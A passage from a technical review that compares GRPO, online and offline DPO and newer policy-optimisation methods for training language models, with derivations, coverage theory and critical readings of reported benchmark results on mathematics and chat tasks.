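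$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big)=\frac{1}{G\sqrt{mn}}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}(s_i-s_j)$$

Online DPO applied to all pairs in the same group gives

$$\frac{\beta}{mn}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\sigma(h_j-h_i)\,(s_i-s_j)$$

Both updates combine the same differences s_i − s_j. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so σ is ½ for every pair and the two updates for a single prompt point in the same direction, although the methods already weight prompts differently. The directions diverge during training because GRPO gives every pair in the group the same weight, while DPO reduces the weight of pairs that the policy has already separated.

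Positive weights can't change whether a pair's update makes its right answer more likely, but they determine where opposing updates balance. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two prompts, each with one right and one wrong answer. The log odds of a right answer are θ for the first prompt and −2θ for the second, so raising the odds for one lowers them for the other. Training starts at θ = 0, where the model gets each prompt right half the time. The table shows where θ settles under each method's average update. GRPO has no KL term here, and online DPO trains on random pairs of freshly sampled responses.

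| Method | First prompt correct | Second prompt correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online DPO, β = 1 | 41% | 67% |
| Online DPO, β = 0.1 | 28% | 87% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 26% | 89% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 16% | 97% |

All four runs compare right answers with wrong ones and push the policy in the same direction on each prompt, but they reach different compromises. DPO stops earliest because its weight on the second prompt falls as the policy improves there. GRPO with large groups goes furthest because the arcsine objective still rewards improvement on a prompt that the model already answers correctly almost every time.

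The table also shows that the claim is closest to true when β is small. With two responses, one right and one wrong, GRPO's update is ½(s⁺ − s⁻) and online DPO's is βσ(h⁻ − h⁺)(s⁺ − s⁻). If β is small, σ stays near ½, and the two updates differ only by a constant factor. Two-response GRPO is therefore the limit of online DPO as β approaches zero, at least for right-or-wrong rewards. The purpose of β is to keep the policy close to the reference policy, and in this limit it no longer does so.

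### Experiments with two responses per prompt

Wu and colleagues questioned GRPO's usual practice of sampling 16 or more responses per prompt. They reasoned that if DPO can learn from one pair of responses, GRPO might be able to as well.

Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The training data were either the MATH problems or 7,500 problems from the DAPO dataset, and each run went through its problems ten times. Every batch contained 512 responses, either 16 for each of 32 prompts or two for each of 256. Because the two-response runs therefore had only an eighth as many updates, Wu and colleagues raised their learning rate eightfold. The two-response runs generated about 150,000 responses and the 16-response runs 1.2 million.

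The table averages the accuracies that they report on five mathematics benchmarks, each measured over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model and training data | Before training | Two responses | 16 responses | Training time, two vs 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 vs 8.5 hours |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 vs 9.3 hours |
| R1-distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 vs 38.4 hours |
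| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 vs 13.3 hours |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 vs 17.7 hours |

Wu and colleagues describe the performance as "on par", which is slightly generous. With the 1.5-billion-parameter models, using 16 responses gave higher average accuracy than using two on every benchmark in all three comparisons. But the differences are small compared with the gains from training, and using two responses took 74% to 84% less time.

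Wu and colleagues did not train any model with DPO, so their results do not directly test whether GRPO and DPO are equivalent. Two-response GRPO also differs from the 16-response algorithm in more than noise. They show that the average advantage is r − p in a group of two and (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) in a very large one, and they describe the difference as merely a scaling factor. But the factor varies with p, which changes the objective from the average success rate to the arcsine objective. The similar scores suggest that the choice of objective mattered little on these benchmarks.

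Small groups are most likely to fall short on hard problems. Wu and colleagues argue that pairs are no less likely to produce at least one correct answer, provided that the total number of responses is the same. But in their main experiment, each problem got 20 attempts over the whole of training in the two-response runs and 160 in the others. If the success rate stayed at 1%, the chance of seeing a correct answer would be 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160. Having fewer attempts could explain the largest deficit in their results, although this is only one result. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult competition, the R1-distilled model solved 47% of problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with two responses, compared with 56% after training with 16.

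A further experiment varied only the group size, keeping the batch at 32 prompts and the learning rate fixed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DAPO problems, average accuracy was 33.9% with two responses per prompt, 34.6% with four, 35.7% with eight and 35.9% with 16. Going from eight responses to 16 raised accuracy by 0.2 points and increased training time from 8.6 hours to 13.3. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are less useful because the paper prints identical scores for the two training datasets, presumably by mistake.

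## Whether the gain comes from fresh samples or from the loss

Most 2024 comparisons of PPO with DPO changed both the loss and the age of the samples. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two by running DPO at several sampling frequencies and comparing it with fully online GRPO. Their results, and most from other groups, suggest that fresh samples bring most of the gain. But the samples don't have to be very fresh, and weak models are an exception.

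### Sampling frequency and loss on one model

All the runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, the model trained on problems from NuminaMath, and a checker rewarded correct answers. For instruction following, it answered 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. The first table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, averaged over 50 attempts. As before, s is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses.

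| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On Math500, online DPO scored 5.0 points higher than offline DPO and 0.6 points higher than GRPO, but the 0.6-point difference is well within the reported error of more than a point. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, even though the policy trained on about 6,400 problems between refreshes.

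For instruction following, two judge models compared the answers on AlpacaEval 2 (with length control) and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The paper's table has two column headings swapped, so the scores below follow a later table that repeats some of them under the right headings.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
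| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the two judges, online DPO scored 27 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 17 points higher on Arena-Hard. It led GRPO by 6 points on AlpacaEval and by less than 1 on Arena-Hard, and GRPO had the best Arena-Hard score when GPT-4o was the judge.

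The mathematics runs don't fully isolate the effect of sampling. The semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference policy along with the generator, while the offline run kept the reference frozen. Updating the reference restrains the policy less, which may account for some of the five-point gap. The instruction-following runs all kept the reference frozen, and the gap there was much larger.

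Lanchantin and colleagues also tried changing the loss. Using all pairs in the DPO loss, which they call GroupDPO, made no substantial difference compared with using one random pair. Neither did adding a GRPO term to GroupDPO. The second result is unsurprising because their formulas imply that, in a group with four right and four wrong answers, the GRPO term initially points in the same direction as the GroupDPO update and is 40% as large at the larger of the two weights they tried. Pang and colleagues, among others, reported in 2024 that iterative DPO benefits from an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. That term had no effect in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, where the probability hardly fell even without it.

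The choice of reward had a much larger effect than any of these changes. Online DPO on the instruction-following data alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task gave 57.3% on Math500. It also gave 65.6 on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4o judge, slightly above the 62.8 from training on instruction following alone.

### The same gap with other losses

Lanchantin and colleagues never ran GRPO offline. They knew of no proof that its token-level importance ratios correct for stale samples.

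*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compares offline and online training of Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss that needs only single responses labelled good or bad. The offline responses came from other models and the online ones from the policy, but the prompts, reward model and number of training examples were the same. For all three losses, the online model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.3 to 1.6 times the offline model's.

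*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gap for three losses. Preference distillation in the next table is DPO with soft labels calculated from a reward model's scores. The starting model, again Llama 3 8B Instruct, had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0%. DPO and preference distillation ran for three passes over the prompts, and REBEL ran for five. The policy in the right-hand column generated new responses before each pass.

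| Loss | Offline | New responses in each pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The losses are 7.4 points apart offline but 2.5 with new responses, so the choice of loss seems to matter more when the samples are old.

These comparisons slightly overstate the value of fresh samples, because the offline runs reused the same pairs in every pass, while the other runs also received newly labelled ones. A fairer control would draw new pairs from the starting model for each pass. Comparing it with the existing runs would show how much of the gain comes from sampling the current policy and how much from having more labelled data.

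### How fresh samples improve coverage

Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Offline data has fixed coverage of the responses the best policy would give. With on-policy training, each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch has better coverage and the next update is more accurate.

They prove this for a simplified model in which a vector of features φ(x,y) describes each response and the policy is

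$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$$

The KL-regularised optimum π* has parameters θ*, and the error r is the distance between θ and θ*. Coverage is the factor by which responses' features vary more under π* than under the sampling policy. If the responses of π* vary in a way that the samples hardly do, comparing those samples reveals little about it. Let C(r) be the worst such factor for any policy within distance r of the optimum. It is at most e^{2r}. After a round of DPO on n comparisons, the error satisfies, with high probability,

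$$r_{k+1}^2\le\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

where c collects the constants and logarithms.

For example, if c is 1, C(r) takes its upper limit, and the starting distance is 3, then C is 403. A round of 403 comparisons lowers the bound on the error to 1. At a distance of 1, C is only 7.4, so a second round of the same size lowers the bound to 0.14, and a third lowers it to 0.057. The three rounds use about 1,200 comparisons. Offline, C stays at 403, so reaching 0.057 would take about 124,000.

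The general result for an error of ε, starting at distance R, is

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The offline figure is a lower bound for the hardest cases and applies to any method that only sees comparisons of the starting policy's responses. It is tempting to say that on-policy training replaces 1/ε² with ln(1/ε), but this is true only of the factor that multiplies coverage. The separate term R²/ε² remains, because the labels are noisy however good the samples are. In the example, an error of 0.01 would still take about 10,000 comparisons in the last round, though offline training would need four million.

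The proof assumes the following:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward.
- The policy class contains π*, and every round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss, always with the original reference policy.
- Under π*, responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as the distance from the optimum grows.
- β is about 1/R, which amounts to assuming that rewards are bounded.
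- Each batch contains at least about C(R) comparisons.

No language model meets all of these conditions, and with 1,000 features the theorem's constants would require billions of comparisons per round. The theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the gain. Its last condition is also a practical limitation, since on-policy training can't start improving a policy whose responses contain too little information about good ones.

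Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that draws half its responses from the policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to make comparisons as informative as possible. In theory, it needs only two rounds and does not depend on the starting policy's coverage. Finding that distribution for a language model would mean optimising over every possible response to every prompt, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. Still, it shows that fixed data can be very useful if it covers the right responses.

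In a summarisation experiment averaged over five runs, a 1.4-billion-parameter model kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO. The offline version stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass through the data. On the chat task, REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to REBEL's moving reference, under which the policy concentrates on fewer and fewer responses. A version that corrects for this rose to 44.1% in the fifth round. The difference is small, but it matches their theory and shows that fresh samples don't make up for a penalty that keeps getting weaker.

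### Generating, telling apart and checking

Tang and colleagues offered an earlier explanation in 2024, which Liu and colleagues summarise as saying that online training emphasises generation over discrimination. Offline DPO teaches a policy to tell which of two given responses is better. A policy can become good at this and still write bad responses. In the earlier example, it produced y₄ 90% of the time, which online training would have penalised.

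*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model and then doing online reinforcement learning gives better results than fitting the policy directly to a set of preferences. This is puzzling because, if the preferences are the only evidence, fitting a reward model to them can only lose information, and sampling from the policy can't create any.

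Of the explanations they considered, the best supported was the gap between generating an answer and checking it. For example, checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is much easier than finding the two factors. In such cases, a reward model that only has to check answers can be relatively simple, and therefore easy to learn from the available preferences. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies. The advantage of online training should therefore be small when checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

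The puzzle arises in studies like *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where both methods used the same comparisons but PPO finished 0.7 points ahead. It doesn't arise in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, because the checker or the reward model kept labelling new responses. Each label added information that the starting model's responses alone could not have provided, which explains part of the much larger gap in those experiments.

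### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that a model's own responses are sometimes worse training data than responses from other models. They trained each of five models with DPO on the same prompts, using either its own responses or ones that other models had written for the public UltraFeedback dataset. The same small preference model labelled both sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

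| Model | Before the round | Other models' responses | Its own responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, first round | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, second round | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Zephyr's second round starts from the model already trained on other models' responses. The last three models are so weak that differences of a point or two mean little, but Zephyr gained much more from other models' responses in the first round and much more from its own in the second. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC on three models, the first-round order stayed the same for all three, so this pattern doesn't seem to depend on the loss.

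Sun and colleagues explain this by two stages: a weak model benefits from diverse examples, because its own samples seldom include a good response, while a stronger model benefits more from high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better but less diverse than the UltraFeedback pairs. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate only to 13.5%, about the same as its own responses did. In the second round, they raised it to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for UltraFeedback and 33.3% for Zephyr's own responses. More than half of the apparent benefit of on-policy data in that round therefore came from better data, which another model could also supply.

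They also propose choosing between the two sources by comparing the model's responses with the dataset's and training on whichever wins more often. Llama 3's responses won 62% of the time. Zephyr's won 40%, then 66% after its first round of training on other models' data. This rule picked the better source in 14 of the 15 DPO comparisons. It is consistent with the condition in Kim and colleagues' theorem that the first batch must contain enough information, and it takes little effort to apply.

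Off-policy pairs can be useful even when neither response is very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter supervised model with DPO, always treating a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's response as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one's. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, for which GPT-4o chose the best responses of much larger models, gave 63.0. The Qwen model that wrote the preferred responses averaged only 57.5. The Allen Institute for AI later used the idea for its Olmo 3 models.

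The loss matters a great deal when the training responses come from weaker models. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a dataset of such responses. Imitating the preferred ones lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Imitation makes the model more like the weak responses, whereas DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. They prove, in a simple mathematical setting, that moving in this direction can improve the model even when both responses come from sources worse than it.

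Another of their experiments shows the effect most clearly. A model that normally used about six bold headings per answer learned to prefer answers with three over answers with two. Imitating the three-heading answers reduced its average to 4.4, but DPO increased it to 81, with almost every word a new heading. Offline pairs can indicate which way to move but not where to stop. With fresh samples, a judge could notice that the headings had become absurd.

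Training the Tülu model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse, perhaps because the training lowered the probability of responses much better than its own. Geng and colleagues compared their data with another fixed dataset, not with online training, so their results show that good offline data can be cheap, but not that it can replace fresh samples.

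### Making offline data match online data

Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that offline data can close the gap with online training. They draw on prospect theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They propose that training should follow the probabilities people perceive, and that online samples happen to be closer to these than offline ones. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a sampling rule that reflects this bias in perception.

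In practice, their method makes two changes to an existing loss:

1. Every k updates, it replaces the reference policy with the policy from one step earlier.
2. It clips each token's probability ratio between policy and reference to the range from 0.22 to 4.48 before calculating the loss.

With these changes, offline DPO, KTO and GRPO matched their online versions in instruction following. Offline GRPO also trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO.

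The result is impressive, but the psychological explanation is doubtful. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference, which has a simpler explanation, at least for DPO. With a frozen reference, a pair's weight falls as the policy learns to separate the two responses. If the reference is always a very recent copy, the implicit rewards stay near zero and the weight stays near its initial value, so the policy keeps learning from pairs that would otherwise have little effect. The method also works in mathematics, where a program judges the answers and human perception of probability should be irrelevant. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter there because the reasoning is in human language.

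The offline data also has to resemble what the model would write. Liu and colleagues sorted their data by the average log probability per token under the starting model. Training on the lowest quarter, where the geometric mean of the token probabilities was between 36% and 70%, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Offline data can therefore match online data only when the starting model already assigns it fairly high probability, which makes it close to on-policy.

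### How stale the samples may be

Tolerating some staleness lets developers generate responses and train at the same time. If every update needs samples from the latest policy, the processors that generate responses and those that train have to wait for each other. Asynchronous training, as in *Tulu 3*'s PPO, avoids this wait. Lanchantin and colleagues expect it to be especially useful for agents, whose attempts at a task can take a long time.

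Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, studied this for GRPO. Suppose the current policy is π_k, but an older policy α wrote the responses, and let σ be the standard deviation of α's rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any new policy π, they prove that the average reward J satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\alpha}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\alpha(y\mid x)}A_\alpha(x,y)\right]-\frac{2(1-\sigma)}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\alpha)-2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\alpha)$$

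where A_α is GRPO's advantage under α, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. The first term is what GRPO maximises, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. The other two are the price of moving away from the sampler and of having already moved away from it. The price is highest for prompts that α almost always gets right or wrong, where σ is close to zero.

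As printed, the bound can't guarantee an improvement. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most ½, so the right-hand side is never above zero (apart from the effect of a small constant that Mroueh and colleagues add to the variance). The proof is easily tightened to replace both factors of 2 with 1, because the difference in average reward between two policies is at most their total variation distance. If α answers a prompt correctly 50% of the time, π_k 55% and π 60%, and the policies differ in nothing else, the tightened bound equals the true improvement of 5 points, whereas the printed one gives −10 points.

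Their experiments refreshed the generator every ten updates. On GSM8K, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 50% accuracy this way and 45% with ordinary on-policy GRPO, which was unstable. But on-policy GRPO also reached 50% when they left out prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, so the improvement did not require stale samples. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the two sampling schedules gave almost the same results. Average accuracy on MATH-500 during training was 85.2% on-policy and 84.7% off-policy.

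The table puts these results beside those of the other studies.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Compared with refreshing every update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, mathematics (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 100 | About the same |
| DPO, instruction following (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 5 or 10 | About the same |
| DPO, instruction following (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 100 | Too unstable |
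| GRPO, mathematics (Mroueh and colleagues) | 10 | The same or better |
| GRPO, mathematics (Liu and colleagues) | 64 | Significantly worse |
| GRPO with Liu and colleagues' changes, mathematics | 64 | The same |

About ten updates seem safe for either loss in these tests, but results beyond that depend on the set-up. In the last row, the model matched fully online GRPO, solving 59.3% of MATH500 problems at the first attempt, but only when the reference policy was updated every 12 to 24 steps. Updating it every step made training collapse.

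The number of updates is only a rough guide to how much staleness matters, because that depends on how far the policy has moved. A high learning rate can make samples stale after a few updates, and long responses magnify small changes in the policy. The GRPO experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the same limits hold for large models with long reasoning.

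Reusing samples can also affect training differently from using old ones. Mroueh and colleagues found that GRPO converged more slowly when it took ten updates on each batch than when it took one update on each of ten new batches from an equally old policy.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why such methods tolerate stale samples, deriving the policy gradient with a group-mean baseline without assuming that the responses come from any particular distribution. GVPO's loss gives an intuition for this. It has the right optimum for any sampler that covers every response, and when the policy equals the reference, its gradient is exactly the group-mean policy gradient, regardless of which model generated the responses. This equality justifies only the first step. For later steps, Yao and colleagues recommend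 limiting how far each update moves the policy and deliberately choosing which samples to train on.

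## Results and costs against PPO and GRPO

The alternatives usually beat PPO and GRPO in their inventors' tests, by up to about five points on mathematics and by more on chat. But the inventors also chose and tuned the baselines, most trained each model only once, and some methods used more responses than others. The leads over GRPO are real in a few cases but probably smaller than reported.

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same data can produce slightly different scores because their random seeds differ. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) provides a rough estimate of this variation. Across three GRPO runs at each model size, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.46 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.44 at 7 billion. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a one-point lead could well be due to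 chance. These scores average 32 attempts per problem, and tests with fewer attempts are noisier.

The main tests differ in almost every respect:

| Method | Models | Training data | Reward | Responses per prompt | Training runs per method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REBEL | Pythia, 1.4B to 6.9B | Forum posts to summarise | Reward model | 2 | 3 |
| GVPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | Checker | 5 | 1 |
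| ReNCE | Qwen3-4B | DAPO and MATH | Checker | 8 | 1 |
| GIFT, chat | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Infinity instructions | Reward model | 16 | 1 |
| GIFT, mathematics | Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | DAPO | Checker | 16 | 1 |

### REBEL on summarisation

Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with PPO, RLOO and DPO in 2024. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries of 600 posts against summaries written by people. The table shows how often each model's summaries won.

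| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| Offline DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| RLOO, two responses | – | – | 74.2% |
| RLOO, four responses | – | – | 77.9% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

REBEL leads PPO by about three points on the two smaller models, more than variation between seeds would easily explain. REBEL also moved slightly further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 32.6 against PPO's 29.3 at 1.4 billion parameters, so part of its lead may come from weaker regularisation towards that policy.

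The comparison with iterative DPO is more informative because Gao and colleagues changed only the loss, using the same reward differences to label a winner and a loser in each pair for DPO. REBEL scored 7.9 and 7.1 points higher. This is better evidence for using the size of the reward than the offline tests by Matrenok and colleagues, in which REBEL did not clearly beat DPO on chat.

At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL, PPO and four-response RLOO are effectively tied. Gao and colleagues copied the PPO and RLOO scores from other papers. The RLOO score comes from Ahmadian and colleagues, whose own PPO run won only 67.6% of the time. The PPO score comes from Huang and colleagues, whose run won 77.6% of the time on the same task with a model of the same size. This 10-point gap between two teams' PPO runs is far larger than the differences between the scores reported for PPO, RLOO and REBEL.

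Which method scores higher can also depend on the benchmark. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B, a second round of REBEL extended its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 to five points. But it also lowered REBEL's Arena-Hard score from 34.5 to 30.4, below the 34.0 that DPO reached with only the first round's data.

### GVPO on mathematics

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the largest lead over GRPO on standard mathematics benchmarks among these tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of nine algorithms for ten passes through the training problems. The table shows accuracy for four of the algorithms.

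| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.7% | 38.6% | 64.0% | 27.2% | 30.7% | 35.0% |
| GRPO | 14.8% | 55.4% | 80.0% | 41.2% | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| ReMax | 17.2% | 60.2% | 82.0% | 40.4% | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| GSPO | 18.3% | 61.4% | 81.6% | 40.4% | 44.7% | 49.3% |
| GVPO | 20.7% | 62.7% | 83.8% | 46.0% | 47.0% | 52.0% |

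REINFORCE++ averaged 47.2% and Dr. GRPO 46.8%. GVPO came first on every benchmark, though sometimes narrowly. On AMC, for example, the scores imply one attempt at each of 83 problems, with GVPO solving 52 and GSPO 51.

Zhang and colleagues also ran GVPO and GRPO with ten seeds each on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model. GVPO again led on all five benchmarks, averaging 42.9% against GRPO's 41.7%. A 1.2-point lead over ten seeds is unlikely to be chance, but it is less than a quarter of the 5.3-point lead in the main table. The smaller model may benefit less from GVPO, or chance may have raised GVPO's score or lowered GRPO's in the single run at 7 billion parameters.

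Two other tests suggest that GVPO's lead is not limited to Qwen's mathematics models. With Llama 3.1 8B, GVPO averaged 27.7% and GRPO 24.4% on the same benchmarks. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2% over five categories with GVPO and 33.0% with GRPO. This gap is much bigger, and the test would be worth repeating with a well-tuned GRPO.

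For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried four learning rates, chose 5 × 10⁻⁶ and used otherwise identical settings for all nine algorithms. The comparison may be unfair because different algorithms can need different settings.

### ReNCE and online DPO

Zhang and Stratos ran into this problem when they compared ReNCE with GRPO, DAPO and semi-online DPO. They made 16 updates on each batch of responses with the other methods but only four with GRPO, which did substantially worse with 16. Their averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

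| Training | Average accuracy | Rounds of generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.8% | 80 |
| GRPO | 60.3% | 200 |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 80 |
| ReNCE | 63.0% | 50 |

Each model attempted each problem four times. Based on the spreads reported for the individual benchmarks, and assuming that the benchmarks vary independently, each average has a standard error of about two points. ReNCE's leads over GRPO and DAPO are therefore within the noise of the evaluation, even without counting variation between training seeds. The individual scores look noisy too. GRPO had the best result on the 2025 AIME (48.3%, against 43.3% for ReNCE) but was nine points behind ReNCE on the 2024 AIME.

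The filtering of prompts matters as much as the loss. Zhang and Stratos compared ReNCE's filter, which also drops prompts that the policy mostly gets right, with DAPO's looser one:

| Loss | DAPO's filter | ReNCE's filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| ReNCE | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| DPO, all pairs | 57.8% | 60.2% |

With DAPO's filter, DAPO wins by almost three points. ReNCE's lead depends on its own stricter filter, which hardly affects DAPO. (The last run in the table also had ReNCE's other training settings, so the filter may not explain the whole rise from 57.8% to 60.2%.)

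Zhang and Stratos conclude that policy gradients with rewards generally beat DPO on reasoning, which seems to conflict with the near tie Lanchantin and colleagues found. But with the stricter filter, the DPO loss scored 60.2%, level with GRPO's 60.3%. Their semi-online DPO run was also unstable, as ReNCE was when they used DAPO's filter. The low score for DPO therefore probably reflects that recipe and doesn't show that a pairwise loss is unsuited to mathematics.

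Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, held that online DPO needs modifying to work well for reasoning. Their method uses a fixed rule to sort each prompt's responses into preference levels, then pairs responses from different levels. It also penalises the policy for moving away from the one that generated the batch. Zhang and Stratos point out that the paper's final results on standard mathematics benchmarks start from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. That model could reason at length before this training began, so the results can't show whether a less capable model would learn to do so from the modified loss.

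*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) adds a pairwise loss to GRPO instead of replacing it. It pairs responses within each GRPO group when their rewards differ by more than a set margin, and adds a DPO-style term for each pair. Yari and Koto trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, with eight responses per prompt. The extra term changed accuracy on GSM8K by at most 0.2 points, but it raised the average over all seven test sets by 1.3 to 1.8 points.

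Some individual gains come from very few answers. The smallest model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 0.8% to 2.1%, which is five correct answers in 240 attempts instead of two. The best β for the added term also varied across models and test sets, so β would be hard to choose in advance. Lanchantin and colleagues, who combined the two losses the other way round, found no substantial difference.

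### GIFT on larger models

Wang's experiments with GIFT include the largest models in these comparisons. For chat, he trained Qwen2.5 models with a learned reward and compared GIFT with GRPO.

| Training | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 32B | Arena-Hard, 7B | Arena-Hard, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.8% | 43.5% | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| GRPO | 35.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| GIFT | 48.8% | 61.4% | 3.0 | 15.3 |

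The AlpacaEval figures control for length and the Arena-Hard figures for style. These corrections matter a lot because GIFT's answers were about twice as long as GRPO's at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 times as long at 32 billion. GIFT also scored higher than GRPO on all seven other benchmarks at both sizes, though Wang notes that several of the gaps are within single-seed noise. On two of the seven, the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher before training with either method than after.

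For mathematics, Wang used two Qwen models with 30 and 35 billion parameters, each with about 3 billion active per token. GIFT learned faster than GRPO, DAPO and GSPO and ended with better overall results.

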